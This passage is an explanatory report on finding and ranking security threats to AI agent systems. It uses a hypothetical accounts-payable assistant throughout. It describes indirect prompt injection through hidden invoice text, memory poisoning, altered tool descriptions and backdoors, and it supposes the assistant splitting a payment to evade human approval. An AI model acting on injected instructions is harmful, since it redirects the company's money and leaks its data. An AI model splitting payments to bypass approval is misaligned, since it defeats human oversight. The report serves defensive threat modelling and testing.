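# Finding and assessing security threats to AI agent systems, before and after deployment

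## What an agent system is and how its security can fail

An AI agent system is a generative AI model, usually a large language model, connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending an email, changing a record, running a program or moving money. Companies use them to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. Agent systems are harder to secure than a model that only answers questions, because any text that reaches the model can influence it, and a misdirected model can damage anything its tools can access.

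In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a formal call for comment on agent security. The document, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The actions are discretionary because the model chooses which to take. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them, and some run with little or no human oversight.

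The scaffold is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending mail, running code or querying a database.

CAISI limited its request to systems whose actions affect "external state", meaning they make persistent changes outside the agent system. This excludes ordinary chatbots and also retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and a model answers from them, unless the developer has set up the retrieval system to act on its own. The request also excludes criminals' use of agents to attack other people's computers. The same model can be out of scope in a program that only summarises invoices and in scope once someone gives that program a payment tool.

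### One run, from email to memory

A hypothetical accounts-payable assistant handles 2,000 supplier emails a day, reads the PDF attachments, queries a database of vendors and their bank details, and prepares payments. It links to the accounting software through a connector that an outside company wrote and maintains. Its memory keeps notes from one run to the next. A person must approve any payment above 5,000 euros, and all others go out without review.

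*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage computer infrastructure, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives a goal, reasons over its context, selects a tool and the arguments for it, observes the result, and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal. For a single invoice of 3,200 euros, the loop might go like this:

1. An email arrives with a PDF attached. The scaffold assembles the model's input from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), any stored notes about this supplier, and the text of the email.
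2. The model produces a short piece of text in a fixed format: a call to the PDF reader, with the file's name as its argument.
3. The scaffold recognises the call, runs the reader and adds the invoice's text to the input.
4. With this longer input, the model produces a query to the vendor database. The scaffold runs the query and adds the bank details on file.
5. The model produces a call that books the invoice through the connector, then a call that prepares a payment of 3,200 euros.
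6. The scaffold compares the amount with the 5,000-euro limit and, since it is lower, releases the payment.
7. The model writes a note, perhaps that this supplier bills monthly. The scaffold stores the note and will load it the next time the supplier writes.

The model produces text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions, so the model has no direct access to the bank. A check in the scaffold, like the one at step 6, therefore applies regardless of what the model has read.

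*Containing the Autonomous Operator* identifies properties of the agent loop that matter for security. Tool results go back into the context, so data from any tool can influence which tool the agent calls next. That choice is open-ended because the agent picks both the function and its arguments at run time. If an agent has memory, a single injected instruction can persist across sessions.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) puts the model's input in a compact form:

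x = S ‖ M ‖ T

Here S is the system prompt, M the records from memory, T the outputs of tools, and ‖ means the scaffold joins the pieces end to end. In this threat model, the attacker cannot change S but can write some of the records in M and influence T. For the accounts-payable assistant, T includes emails and attachments, which anyone who knows the company's address can send. M is only a little safer, because the assistant writes its notes after reading T.

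A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The assistant has trust boundaries where supplier mail enters, where the connector returns data, where stored notes re-enter the input, and where the model's output becomes a payment. A defender can put a check at any of these points. But once the scaffold has joined S, M and T into one text, there is no trust boundary inside that text.

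### Why data can act as a command

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that all input tokens pass through the same attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates each token to the others), which has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only ever predicts the "next token". A language model has no equivalent of the setting that makes a database treat a customer's input strictly as data.

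In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, to make the agent act for the attacker. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate adds invisible text telling the model to approve the application. In accounts payable, white text on an invoice might direct the assistant to replace a vendor's bank details. The attacker can do this by email, without an account on the company's systems.

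Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications. They described how an attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, send it directly by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. A short first instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They also predicted that an injection copied into memory would outlast the session in which it arrived. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI calls such attacks on agents "agent hijacking" and traces them to the same design, in which developers combine trusted instructions and task data into a single input.

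Attackers can reach an agent through more than messages from strangers. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes instructions hidden in a tool's metadata, the description that a connector supplies so that the model knows how to use the tool. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, and the agent takes in the description as part of its context. The company that maintains the connector can therefore influence the accounts-payable assistant without sending it an invoice. The paper traces this attack and memory poisoning to the same root cause.

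Developers use special tags to label each passage as system, user or tool text, and train the model to give tool text no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how closely a model's internal representation of text follows these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Then they put text written in the style of a user inside tool tags. On four models, the classifier gave this text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text, which indicates that the tags did not govern how the models perceived it.

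How strongly a model misread the command as user text also predicted whether the attack succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the command constant and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70 per cent when it registered most. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though they probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In another of their tests, plain injections worked 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every model but one, and 26 per cent of the time on that one. They attribute the resistance to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which would not protect them against unfamiliar ones.

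The confusion can arise without an attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies harmless text that looks like an instruction, such as to-do notes and formatting hints left in a document, and reports that real failures often come from it. Supplier mail is full of such text. An invoice is a request to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date, so the assistant cannot ignore every request in an email. It has to act on some and refuse others, depending on who is entitled to ask for what.

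It is an open question whether better training can restore the missing separation between instructions and data. LLMON wraps each instruction and each piece of data in a labelled block and trains models to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such labelling promising, but warns that the delimiters and role labels now in use do not create a hard security boundary. *ATrust* (2026) objects to defences that draw the boundary once, around the user's original request, and proposes admitting further information as the task requires it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully close the gap, and advises designers to limit what a model can do when it mistakes data for instructions. His assumption is the safer one when assessing a system today. It means treating any text an outsider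 can write as a possible command, and asking what the tools would allow if the model followed it.

### Threat, vulnerability, risk and incident

Security specialists distinguish between these terms, and the distinctions matter because different methods find different things. NIST's online glossary lists many definitions of *threat*. The definition from the catalogue of security controls that CAISI refers its respondents to covers any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through a system, for instance by unauthorised access or by modification of information. A fraudster who might send the assistant a doctored invoice is a threat, even if the assistant would not fall for it.

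A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system. NIST's definition covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in code. If the accounts-payable assistant can change a vendor's bank details based on an email, and nobody phones the vendor to check, the system has a vulnerability that a better model would not remove.

Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be, as NIST's *risk* entry sets out. Suppose one supplier email in 100,000 led to a false payment of 4,000 euros. At 2,000 emails a day and 250 working days a year, the assistant handles 500,000 emails a year, so the company should expect five false payments and a loss of 20,000 euros annually. A filter that stopped half the attacks would halve the expected loss, as would an approval limit that held the average loss per false payment to 2,000 euros. Expected loss is the simplest way to combine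 likelihood and severity, but it can hide a rare disaster, such as a note planted in the assistant's memory that redirects every later payment meant for a large supplier.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. It often takes further analysis to establish that an adverse event is an incident. Each of the 2,000 emails is an event. A payment to the wrong account is an adverse event, even if a clerk mistyped a digit. NIST's *Computer Security Incident* entry defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates law or security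 policy.

None of these definitions requires an attacker. NIST's definition of *threat source* includes situations that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability, and a breach of policy counts as an incident regardless of who or what caused it.

### Three sources of risk from the model

Agent systems also have the flaws of ordinary software, such as weak authentication. CAISI set those aside and asked about the risks that come from putting a machine-learning model in the system. It named three sources of these risks.

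Adversarial data can reach the model while it is running, as in indirect prompt injection, or during training, when an attacker poisons the data it learns from. A doctored invoice reaches the model while it is running. Poisoning might happen if the company fine-tuned its model on past correspondence in which a fraudster had planted misleading examples.

An attacker may also have planted a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular trigger appears and then do what the attacker intended. A backdoored model could process invoices correctly for months and misdirect a payment only when a certain reference number appeared. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger.

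The remaining source is a model that nobody has compromised. CAISI mentions the pursuit of misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not want. If the company measures its assistant by how quickly it clears the queue, the assistant might split a 9,000-euro invoice into two payments of 4,500 euros to avoid waiting for a slow approver. The supplier would receive the right amount, but the assistant would have bypassed the only human check on its spending.

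The three categories partly overlap. CAISI's request lists data poisoning with adversarial attacks, while its announcement a few days later puts poisoned models under "insecure models". In practice, it matters more that the same visible failure, such as money in the wrong account, can come from any of the three. Depending on the category, finding the cause means examining what the agent read, where its components came from, or how it behaves when left alone.

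### Which methods apply when

In question 3(a) of the request, CAISI asks which methods developers could use to "anticipate, identify, and assess" security threats, risks or vulnerabilities while building an agent system. In the sub-questions, it asks which methods could detect incidents after deployment, how all these methods compare with traditional information security, including supply-chain security, how mature they are in research and in applied use, and what resources or information would help. In question 3(b), CAISI notes that not every threat applies to every agent system and asks how the security of a particular system might be assessed. Comments closed on 9 March 2026. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement in the responses that established security practice remains relevant but needs adapting.

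The methods follow the life of a system, and the accounts-payable assistant would need all of them.

| Stage | Method | Use in the accounts-payable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Threat modelling: a structured account of what needs protection, who might attack it, by which routes and with what effect; then ranking | Trace the routes from a supplier's PDF to a payment and decide which to test first |
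| Choice of components | Supplier checks and a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components with versions and origins | Establish who made the model and the connector, and who can change them |
| Built system, before launch | Hijacking tests, with attacks that testers revise after each failure | Hide instructions in test invoices and count how many lead to a false payment |
| Built system, before launch | Tests for out-of-scope actions without an attacker | Create a backlog and watch for split payments |
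| Operation | Traces (ordered records of each run) and detectors (rules, statistical tests or models that flag suspicious activity) | Flag a payment that follows a change of bank details |
| After an alert | Investigation | Work back from the payment to the email, note or tool result behind it |

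## Modelling the threats to an agent at the design stage

Threat modelling takes the least work before the system is built, when the team can remove a tool or move a check by changing a diagram. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free advice on software security, uses four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. For a new agent, the first two questions take most of the effort.

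### Drawing the system and marking its boundaries

Analysts usually begin with a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves between the parts of a system. The diagram has four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows that connect them (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*). For the accounts-payable assistant, the external entities are the suppliers, the clerk who approves large payments, the bank, and the company that maintains the connector. The processes are the scaffold, the model, the PDF reader and the connector. The data stores are the mailbox, the vendor database, the memory and the accounting ledger.

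Some of the design is still undecided at this stage. Suppose the designers want the assistant to update vendor records as well as read them, because suppliers email new bank details. Suppose they also rent a model that runs on the provider's servers.

The arrows need more thought than in a conventional program, where a programmer has decided which data leads to which action and the diagram only needs to show the calls in the code. An agent chooses its tools at run time, so anything the model reads could lead to anything it can do. Outsiders can influence four of the things the assistant reads: emails, attachments, the connector's text and, indirectly, its own stored notes. The model can take four actions with lasting effects: changing a vendor record, booking an invoice, preparing a payment and writing a note. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 routes to consider. Letting the assistant reply to suppliers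 by email would add four more routes.

Next, the analysts mark the trust boundaries on the diagram. Four are familiar and lie at the assistant's inputs and its payments. A fifth lies between the assistant and the model provider, which receives every input, often including a supplier's bank details. The sixth lies between the model and the clerk who approves payments above 5,000 euros, because the clerk may rely on a summary from the model that a stranger's email may have influenced.

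The analysts then list the assets: money, correct bank details, confidential supplier records, the ability to pay on time, a working approval rule, and a reliable record of who did what.

MAESTRO's *Templates*, a set of forms from a playbook for modelling agents, has a field for the agent's level of autonomy: a person approves every action, a person can intervene, or the agent acts alone. The assistant's level changes at 5,000 euros, so the analysts should record the level for each action.

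*Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security-testing company Bishop Fox, offers a useful starting list of attackers. For an agent that books business travel, it considers employees who make honest mistakes, outside companies whose systems try to steer the agent, and malicious people inside or outside the firm. It adds that some organisations treat their own agents as insider threats from the start. The most important thing about each attacker is what they can write to or control. For example, a stranger can write to the assistant's mailbox, the connector's maintainer can change what a tool does and how the connector describes it, and an employee may be able to copy a password.

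### From a catalogue to a table of threats

With the diagram in hand, the analysts go through a catalogue of threats at each element. The best-known catalogue is STRIDE, which Bishop Fox traces to Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its name comes from six categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). For the assistant's memory, they lead to questions such as these:

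- Spoofing: could an outsider's claim enter the memory as if it were the assistant's own conclusion?
- Tampering: could an email change an existing note about a supplier?
- Repudiation: could anyone later tell which email a note came from?
- Information disclosure: could a note about one supplier turn up in a run for another?
- Denial of service: could notes pile up until they crowd the invoice out of the model's input?
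- Elevation of privilege: could a note exempt a supplier's invoices from approval?

If the answer to a question is yes, the analysts turn it into a testable threat by naming the attacker, the route, the action the attacker wants, and the effect. For example, they would replace "memory poisoning", which is too general to test, with "a fraudster sends an email that leaves a false account number in the notes". The table shows the resulting threats for the whole assistant.

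| Threat | Attacker | Route | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | A fraudster who knows the company's email address | Hidden text in a PDF invoice, through the PDF reader into the model's input | The assistant overwrites a real vendor's account number in the database | The company pays that vendor's next invoices to the fraudster |
| Planted note | A fraudster posing as a supplier | An email that leads the assistant to write a note, which the scaffold loads in later runs | The assistant pays into the account in the note instead of the one on file | Payments go astray even after someone deletes the email |
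| Altered connector | The connector's maintainer, or someone who has broken into its systems | A new tool description, sent after the company approved the old one | The assistant copies vendor records into an extra field of each booking | Vendors' bank details leave the company |
| Leak through a payment | A supplier curious about a competitor | Hidden text in an attachment | The assistant copies the competitor's record into a payment's reference line | The supplier reads the record on its own bank statement |
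| Flood of documents | Anyone who can send email | Thousands of very long attachments | The assistant reads them all | Genuine invoices miss their due dates and the bill for the model rises |
| Overloaded approver | A fraudster | Dozens of invoices just above 5,000 euros, with text that shapes the model's summaries | The assistant sends the clerk a long queue of reassuring summaries | The clerk approves a false payment |
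| Borrowed login | An employee who has copied the assistant's password | Direct use of the connector, outside any run | The employee books a false invoice | The records name the assistant, and nobody can tell who acted |
| Split payment | None | A target for clearing the queue, combined with the 5,000-euro limit | The assistant pays a 9,000-euro invoice in two parts of 4,500 euros | Money leaves without the approval that the company requires |

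The leak through a payment shows why it helps to draw every flow. A payment carries a line of text, written by the model, to whoever receives it. A designer might overlook this way of passing information to a supplier because the assistant has no tool for sending mail.

The check needed for an altered connector depends on when it was altered. *Securing Agentic AI* describes hostile instructions in a tool's description, which a company could look for when it first approves the connector. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* describes a "rug pull", in which the server behind a tool changes the description after the user has approved it. Checking the supplier once would not stop this, so the scaffold would have to detect the change.

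Writing threats out in full also shows which steps they share. Changing a vendor's bank details and planting a note both end with a payment into an account that nobody at the company has confirmed. A scaffold that compared each account with the one a clerk last confirmed by phone would stop both. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, looked for shared steps in attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. It mapped the attacks step by step and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Designers can use a table of threats to do a rough version of this analysis before any attack has happened.

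### What the agent-specific catalogues add

STRIDE dates from long before language-model agents, so analysts usually supplement it. OWASP's guide lists seventeen threats to agents and sorts them with six questions about whether the agent decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people to do its work, and works with other agents. For the accounts-payable assistant, only the last answer is no. That removes three threats, all specific to multi-agent systems, which OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) covers separately. The analysts look for the other fourteen in the diagram.

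OWASP also models the threats to an agent that processes employees' expense claims. In its memory attack, which is subtler than planting a note, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims. The agent flags them at first, then starts to treat the pattern as normal and approves the claims. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this attack because no claim needs to contain one. The accounts-payable assistant could be vulnerable to the same attack if its notes record which oddities the clerk let through.

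In December 2025, OWASP also published a shorter list of ten categories: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The launch article, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduces the list as a shared language for builders and defenders and gives a named example for six of the categories. The short list is convenient for a first discussion or a report to managers, while the longer one is better for working through a diagram.

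The next table labels the assistant's threats with the closest headings from each list.

| Threat to the assistant | STRIDE | OWASP's seventeen threats | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | Tampering; elevation of privilege | Tool misuse; goal manipulation | Goal hijack |
| Planted note | Tampering | Memory poisoning | Memory and context poisoning |
| Altered connector | Tampering; information disclosure | Protocol abuse; supply-chain compromise | Supply-chain vulnerabilities |
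| Leak through a payment | Information disclosure | Tool misuse | Tool misuse |
| Flood of documents | Denial of service | Resource overload | No close match |
| Overloaded approver | No close match | Overwhelming the human in the loop | Exploitation of human trust |
| Borrowed login | Spoofing; repudiation | Identity spoofing; untraceability | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Split payment | Elevation of privilege, at a stretch | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | Rogue agents |

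These labels are not applied consistently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify an attack on Amazon Q, a coding agent, as tool misuse. OWASP's longer guide, in its edition of the same month, lists it under supply-chain attacks because someone had slipped a destructive prompt into the agent's code repository. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the loss of a database at the software company Replit as an example of a rogue agent. The guide also lists that incident under supply-chain attacks, though its account mentions no compromised supplier.

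Threat numbers can also mislead, because guides use the same number for different threats. T17 means supply-chain compromise in OWASP's current guide, but in MAESTRO's guide to combining frameworks it means semantic drift, a gradual change in what a search of stored documents returns. A team should therefore keep the full description of each threat and use the label only to look it up.

MAESTRO is a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it and listed the threats to look for in each:

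1. Foundation models, such as the rented model.
2. Data operations, including databases and document retrieval.
3. Agent frameworks, the software libraries from which developers build agents.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, such as servers and cloud accounts.
5. Evaluation and observability, which covers testing and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which runs through all the other layers.
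7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and other agents.

This check turns up threats to the assistant that the table missed. At the infrastructure layer, someone who breaks into the server could take the connector's keys and make payments without involving the model. At the observability layer, Huang lists leaks of sensitive data through logs. The assistant's traces will be full of bank details, which anyone with access to the traces can read. An analyst who follows an invoice through the system may never look at the server or the traces.

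MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, and it grades the evidence for them. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one is one that a real attacker has used in an incident. Version 5.0.0, which introduced the grades, held 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Zenity, an agent-security company that helped write the entries on agents, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques added through its work with ATLAS, including context poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the material an agent's model works from. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS is now released monthly and that users can filter techniques by grade.

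The grades help because other catalogues mix observed attacks with imagined ones. MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, for example, includes an expense agent much like OWASP's and presents its cases as plausible scenarios rather than real incidents. A team with time to examine only a few threats can use ATLAS to see which ones attackers have already carried out. A low grade is only weak evidence that a threat is unlikely, though, because attackers have had little time to target new kinds of system. And because ATLAS records what adversaries do, an analyst would not expect it to include the split payment.

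### Why an agent strains STRIDE

In STRIDE, the analyst works through the elements of a diagram, and the type of element determines which threats to consider. This assumes each element has a fixed role. Bishop Fox argues that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. It may be a trusted insider to one part of the system and a potentially hostile outsider to another.

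An analyst could draw the accounts-payable assistant as a process, a data store or an actor, and may miss different threats with each choice. As a process, it takes in an invoice and produces a payment. The analyst asks whether someone could tamper with its code or overload it, but may miss that an email can change its behaviour without changing the code. As a data store, it holds supplier notes and whatever the model has read during the run. The analyst asks who could read or alter those contents. But stored data ordinarily has no authority of its own, so the analyst has little reason to ask about elevation of privilege and misses a note that exempts a supplier from approval. As an actor, the assistant logs in to the accounting software and requests payments, much as a clerk would. The analyst asks whether someone could impersonate it and whether the records would show who gave the order,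 but may forget what it stores.

A team can keep using STRIDE by drawing the assistant three times, once in each role, and going through the questions for each. This makes the session longer and somewhat repetitive.

Bishop Fox considers STRIDE alone enough for the simplest version of its travel example, in which the agent only retrieves employee profiles and approved vendors from an internal database. Replacing that agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. This may underestimate the risk, since an employee who can edit a free-text field in a profile could plant an instruction there, but the agent has little power to misuse. STRIDE becomes less adequate as designers add outside sources and tools.

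### Extending STRIDE or replacing it

Huang argues for a separate framework. He reviews six established methods, including STRIDE, and finds that each would need substantial additions for agents. In his view, they are poorly suited to unpredictable decisions and to goals that drift from their intended purpose, lack guidance on attacks against machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and give too little coverage to collusion between agents. The split payment supports part of his argument. STRIDE's elevation of privilege category normally covers someone gaining rights, but the assistant got around the approval rule using rights it already had. An analyst who worked only through STRIDE's six categories could easily miss this.

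One argument for extending STRIDE to agents is that researchers have already adapted it for cars, connected devices and industrial control systems, as Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note. Many developers also know its categories, which still describe most of the harm an agent can do. Bishop Fox's example applies both MAESTRO and STRIDE to a travel agent that can write to the database of approvals. This is excessive permission under MAESTRO and tampering under STRIDE, and either description would lead a team to remove the permission.

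MAESTRO's layers also don't always make clear where a threat belongs. Bishop Fox gives two examples of an over-privileged agent that could alter approvals, and puts the threat in layer 6 in one and layer 4 in the other. It puts a malicious reply from an airline's website in layer 7, while MAESTRO's guide to combining frameworks puts indirect prompt injection in layer 3. Two careful teams could therefore find the same threats and assign them to different layers. This does little harm if the layers are only a checklist of places to look, but if a company assigned responsibility by layer, two teams could each assume the other was handling a threat.

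The two positions are closer than they first seem. Huang lists extending STRIDE's categories among MAESTRO's principles, OWASP calls MAESTRO an extension of STRIDE, and the playbook recommends using STRIDE first and then MAESTRO for a full assessment of a company. OWASP follows no fixed method in its guide, partly because a complicated one can put newcomers off. For a single agent such as the accounts-payable assistant, it is probably enough to use STRIDE alongside OWASP's list and then go quickly through MAESTRO's seven layers. The full MAESTRO analysis makes more sense when several agents work together or when different teams run the model, the servers and the monitoring.

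The comparison so far rests on arguments and examples. Huang reports no trial in which analysts found more threats with MAESTRO than with STRIDE, and Bishop Fox illustrates the frameworks with a travel agent it devised itself.

### Three methods applied to one firm's email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three threat-modelling methods on a real system. To choose them, they searched the research literature in June 2025 for ways to model threats to generative AI and narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight.

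The AI-as-a-Service framework groups a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group. ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific assets, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to the data-flow diagram. It is the only one of the three with its own software, which draws on outside sources such as MITRE ATLAS to help the analyst find threats.

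The test system belonged to a small or medium-sized company and closely resembles the accounts-payable assistant. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, checks them, and produces market reports tailored to each customer. The diagram contained 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers counted 3 processes as using a language model but classed 4 as aided by generative AI, and they analysed only those 4 and the data flows in and out of them.

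The common standard for comparison was OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, an older list that covers language-model software in general. One category, weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some systems use to search documents, did not apply. Of the remaining nine, the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three: disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and excessive consumption of computing resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered those three and prompt injection.

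Using the three methods, the researchers found no threats in five categories: supply-chain vulnerabilities, excessive agency (giving a system more freedom or power than it should have), improper handling of the model's output, leakage of the system prompt, and misinformation. If the accounts-payable team had relied on any one of these methods, it could have missed both the altered connector and the split payment. The failure to find supply-chain vulnerabilities is a particular problem for the company in the study, because it rents its models instead of building them.

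The threats each method found seem to have depended more on its list of threats than on how it arranged them. The AI-as-a-Service framework extends STRIDE with attacks on machine learning, including attempts to extract a model or infer its training data, but its catalogue lacked prompt injection. ThreatFinderAI had newer material to draw on and specialised software, yet it too left out excessive agency. With little effort, a team can check its finished table against a second, recent list.

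The category counts depend partly on judgement. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates an input to alter the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. This is close to prompt injection, and a more lenient reader might have counted it as such, but the researchers chose to map threats to categories only when the match was clear. They also describe ThreatFinderAI as having the broadest coverage. It did find threats in the widest range of places, but ADMIn covered the same four categories.

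Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the exercise and rated each method on seven criteria, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every criterion, including the effort it would take to use regularly. ADMIn scored lower than the other two on finding relevant threats and suggesting clear remedies. The researchers suspect that this is partly because one of ADMIn's three main headings covers attacks on models, and the company does not develop its own models. All three methods scored worst on threats involving human behaviour.

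The developers' comments are more informative than their ratings. The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One admitted that the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The accounts-payable assistant creates the same risk whenever it sends bank details to an outside model provider. To adopt such a method, the developers wanted templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their existing work-tracking system.

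The researchers call the study exploratory. It covered only one company's email system, so it cannot establish how the methods would rank on a coding agent or a bank's payment system. The developers rated methods they had read about but not used, and the report they read included the coverage results, so their preference for ThreatFinderAI is not independent confirmation that it works better. The researchers measured which categories each method covered but did not attack the system to find out which threats were real, so a method would not have scored lower for listing many false threats. They also did not test MAESTRO or use OWASP's newer agentic lists. The gaps they found are stronger evidence than the ranking because all three methods had them.

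### Generating a threat model from code

Even a good method takes time, and its results depend on the analyst. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study by Scandariato and colleagues, which found that STRIDE was relatively slow and that analysts using it overlooked threats. They also cite Mbaka and colleagues, who found that written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete. A team should therefore keep a short written account of how the system works, like the seven-step run of the accounts-payable assistant, with the diagram.

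Some of this work could be automated. Schneider and Scandariato extracted data-flow diagrams from the source code of Java applications. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest extending that work to lists of software dependencies, bills of materials and the files that define an application's containers, which would add some of the supply-chain information that all three of their methods lacked. They also cite a concept by Jedrzejewski and colleagues, in which a language model looks up security knowledge and uses it to draft a threat model and keep it current. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe both ideas as promising but report no trial of either on an agent.

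A program that reads the accounts-payable assistant's code could list the tools, the data stores and the 5,000-euro limit. The code would not show that the clerk approves forty payments in the last half-hour of the day, or whether anyone phones a supplier about a new account number. The program also could not help in the first design session, because there would be no code to read yet. It may be most useful for comparing each new version of the system with the diagram and reporting what has changed.

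A fair test of a generated threat model would use a system whose vulnerabilities the testers already knew. They would count how many of those vulnerabilities the model included and how many of its other threats were impossible. Agreement with a human analyst would be weaker evidence, because analysts often miss threats too.

### Signs of a poor threat model

A poor threat model often contains threats that no test could check. From "The agent may be manipulated", a tester can't tell what input to send or what result to look for. OWASP's expense example, in which an attacker exploits a weak role check to make the agent switch to an administrator's role, has a milder form of this problem. That level of detail is reasonable in a general guide, but a team that copied the example would still have to say which check is weak and what request might get past it. A tester can check the threat of changed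 bank details by sending an invoice with hidden text and seeing whether the account number in the database changes.

The diagram may also be out of date. Suppose someone gives the accounts-payable assistant an email tool three months after launch. The analysis covers 16 routes, but there are now 20, and the assumption that the assistant cannot write to suppliers is wrong. A reviewer can catch this in minutes by comparing the tools in the scaffold's settings with those on the diagram. A new model, a changed tool description or a higher approval limit should prompt the same review.

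A table with exactly one threat for each heading in a catalogue suggests that the team worked through the headings without analysing the system, because the threats to a real system are less evenly spread. The accounts-payable assistant, for example, could send money to the wrong account in several ways, but it probably faces no threats that involve generating malicious programs, because it runs no code of its own. Reviewers should also be suspicious if every threat has an outside attacker, since that leaves out dishonest employees, honest mistakes, and an assistant that splits payments to meet a target.

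Finally, a threat model may have no effect on the design. Bishop Fox judges a threat model by whether it improves the environment, and considers that more important than following any one framework. Each threat should have an owner and a decision to change the design, add a check, test the threat, or accept it and record why. After seeing how a stranger's invoice could overwrite a vendor's account number, the accounts-payable team might well decide to let the assistant only read vendor records and have a clerk make the changes.

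## Ranking threats and deciding what to test first

The accounts-payable team has a table of eight threats, plus those it found by going through MAESTRO's layers. It cannot test them all at once, so it has to rank them by estimating how likely each one is to succeed and how much damage it would do. Likelihood is usually harder to estimate.

### Attack trees and attack paths

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and works backwards from it. Each branch is a way of reaching the goal, and the analyst breaks each branch into steps small enough to judge. The attacker needs any one branch at an OR node, all of them at an AND node, and all of them in a fixed order at a sequential AND node. An attack path is one complete route from an entry point to the goal.

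Suppose the team has gone ahead with its change to the design, so that the assistant can only ask a clerk to update a vendor's record. Part of the tree for stealing a payment might then look like this:

- Goal: a supplier's payment reaches the fraudster's account (any one of these is enough)
  - False bank details (all steps, in order)
    - The fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text
    - The assistant asks the clerk to change the vendor's account number
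    - The clerk accepts the change
  - Planted note (all steps, in order)
    - An email leads the assistant to store a false account number
    - The assistant uses the note in a later run instead of the database
  - Altered connector (all steps, in order)
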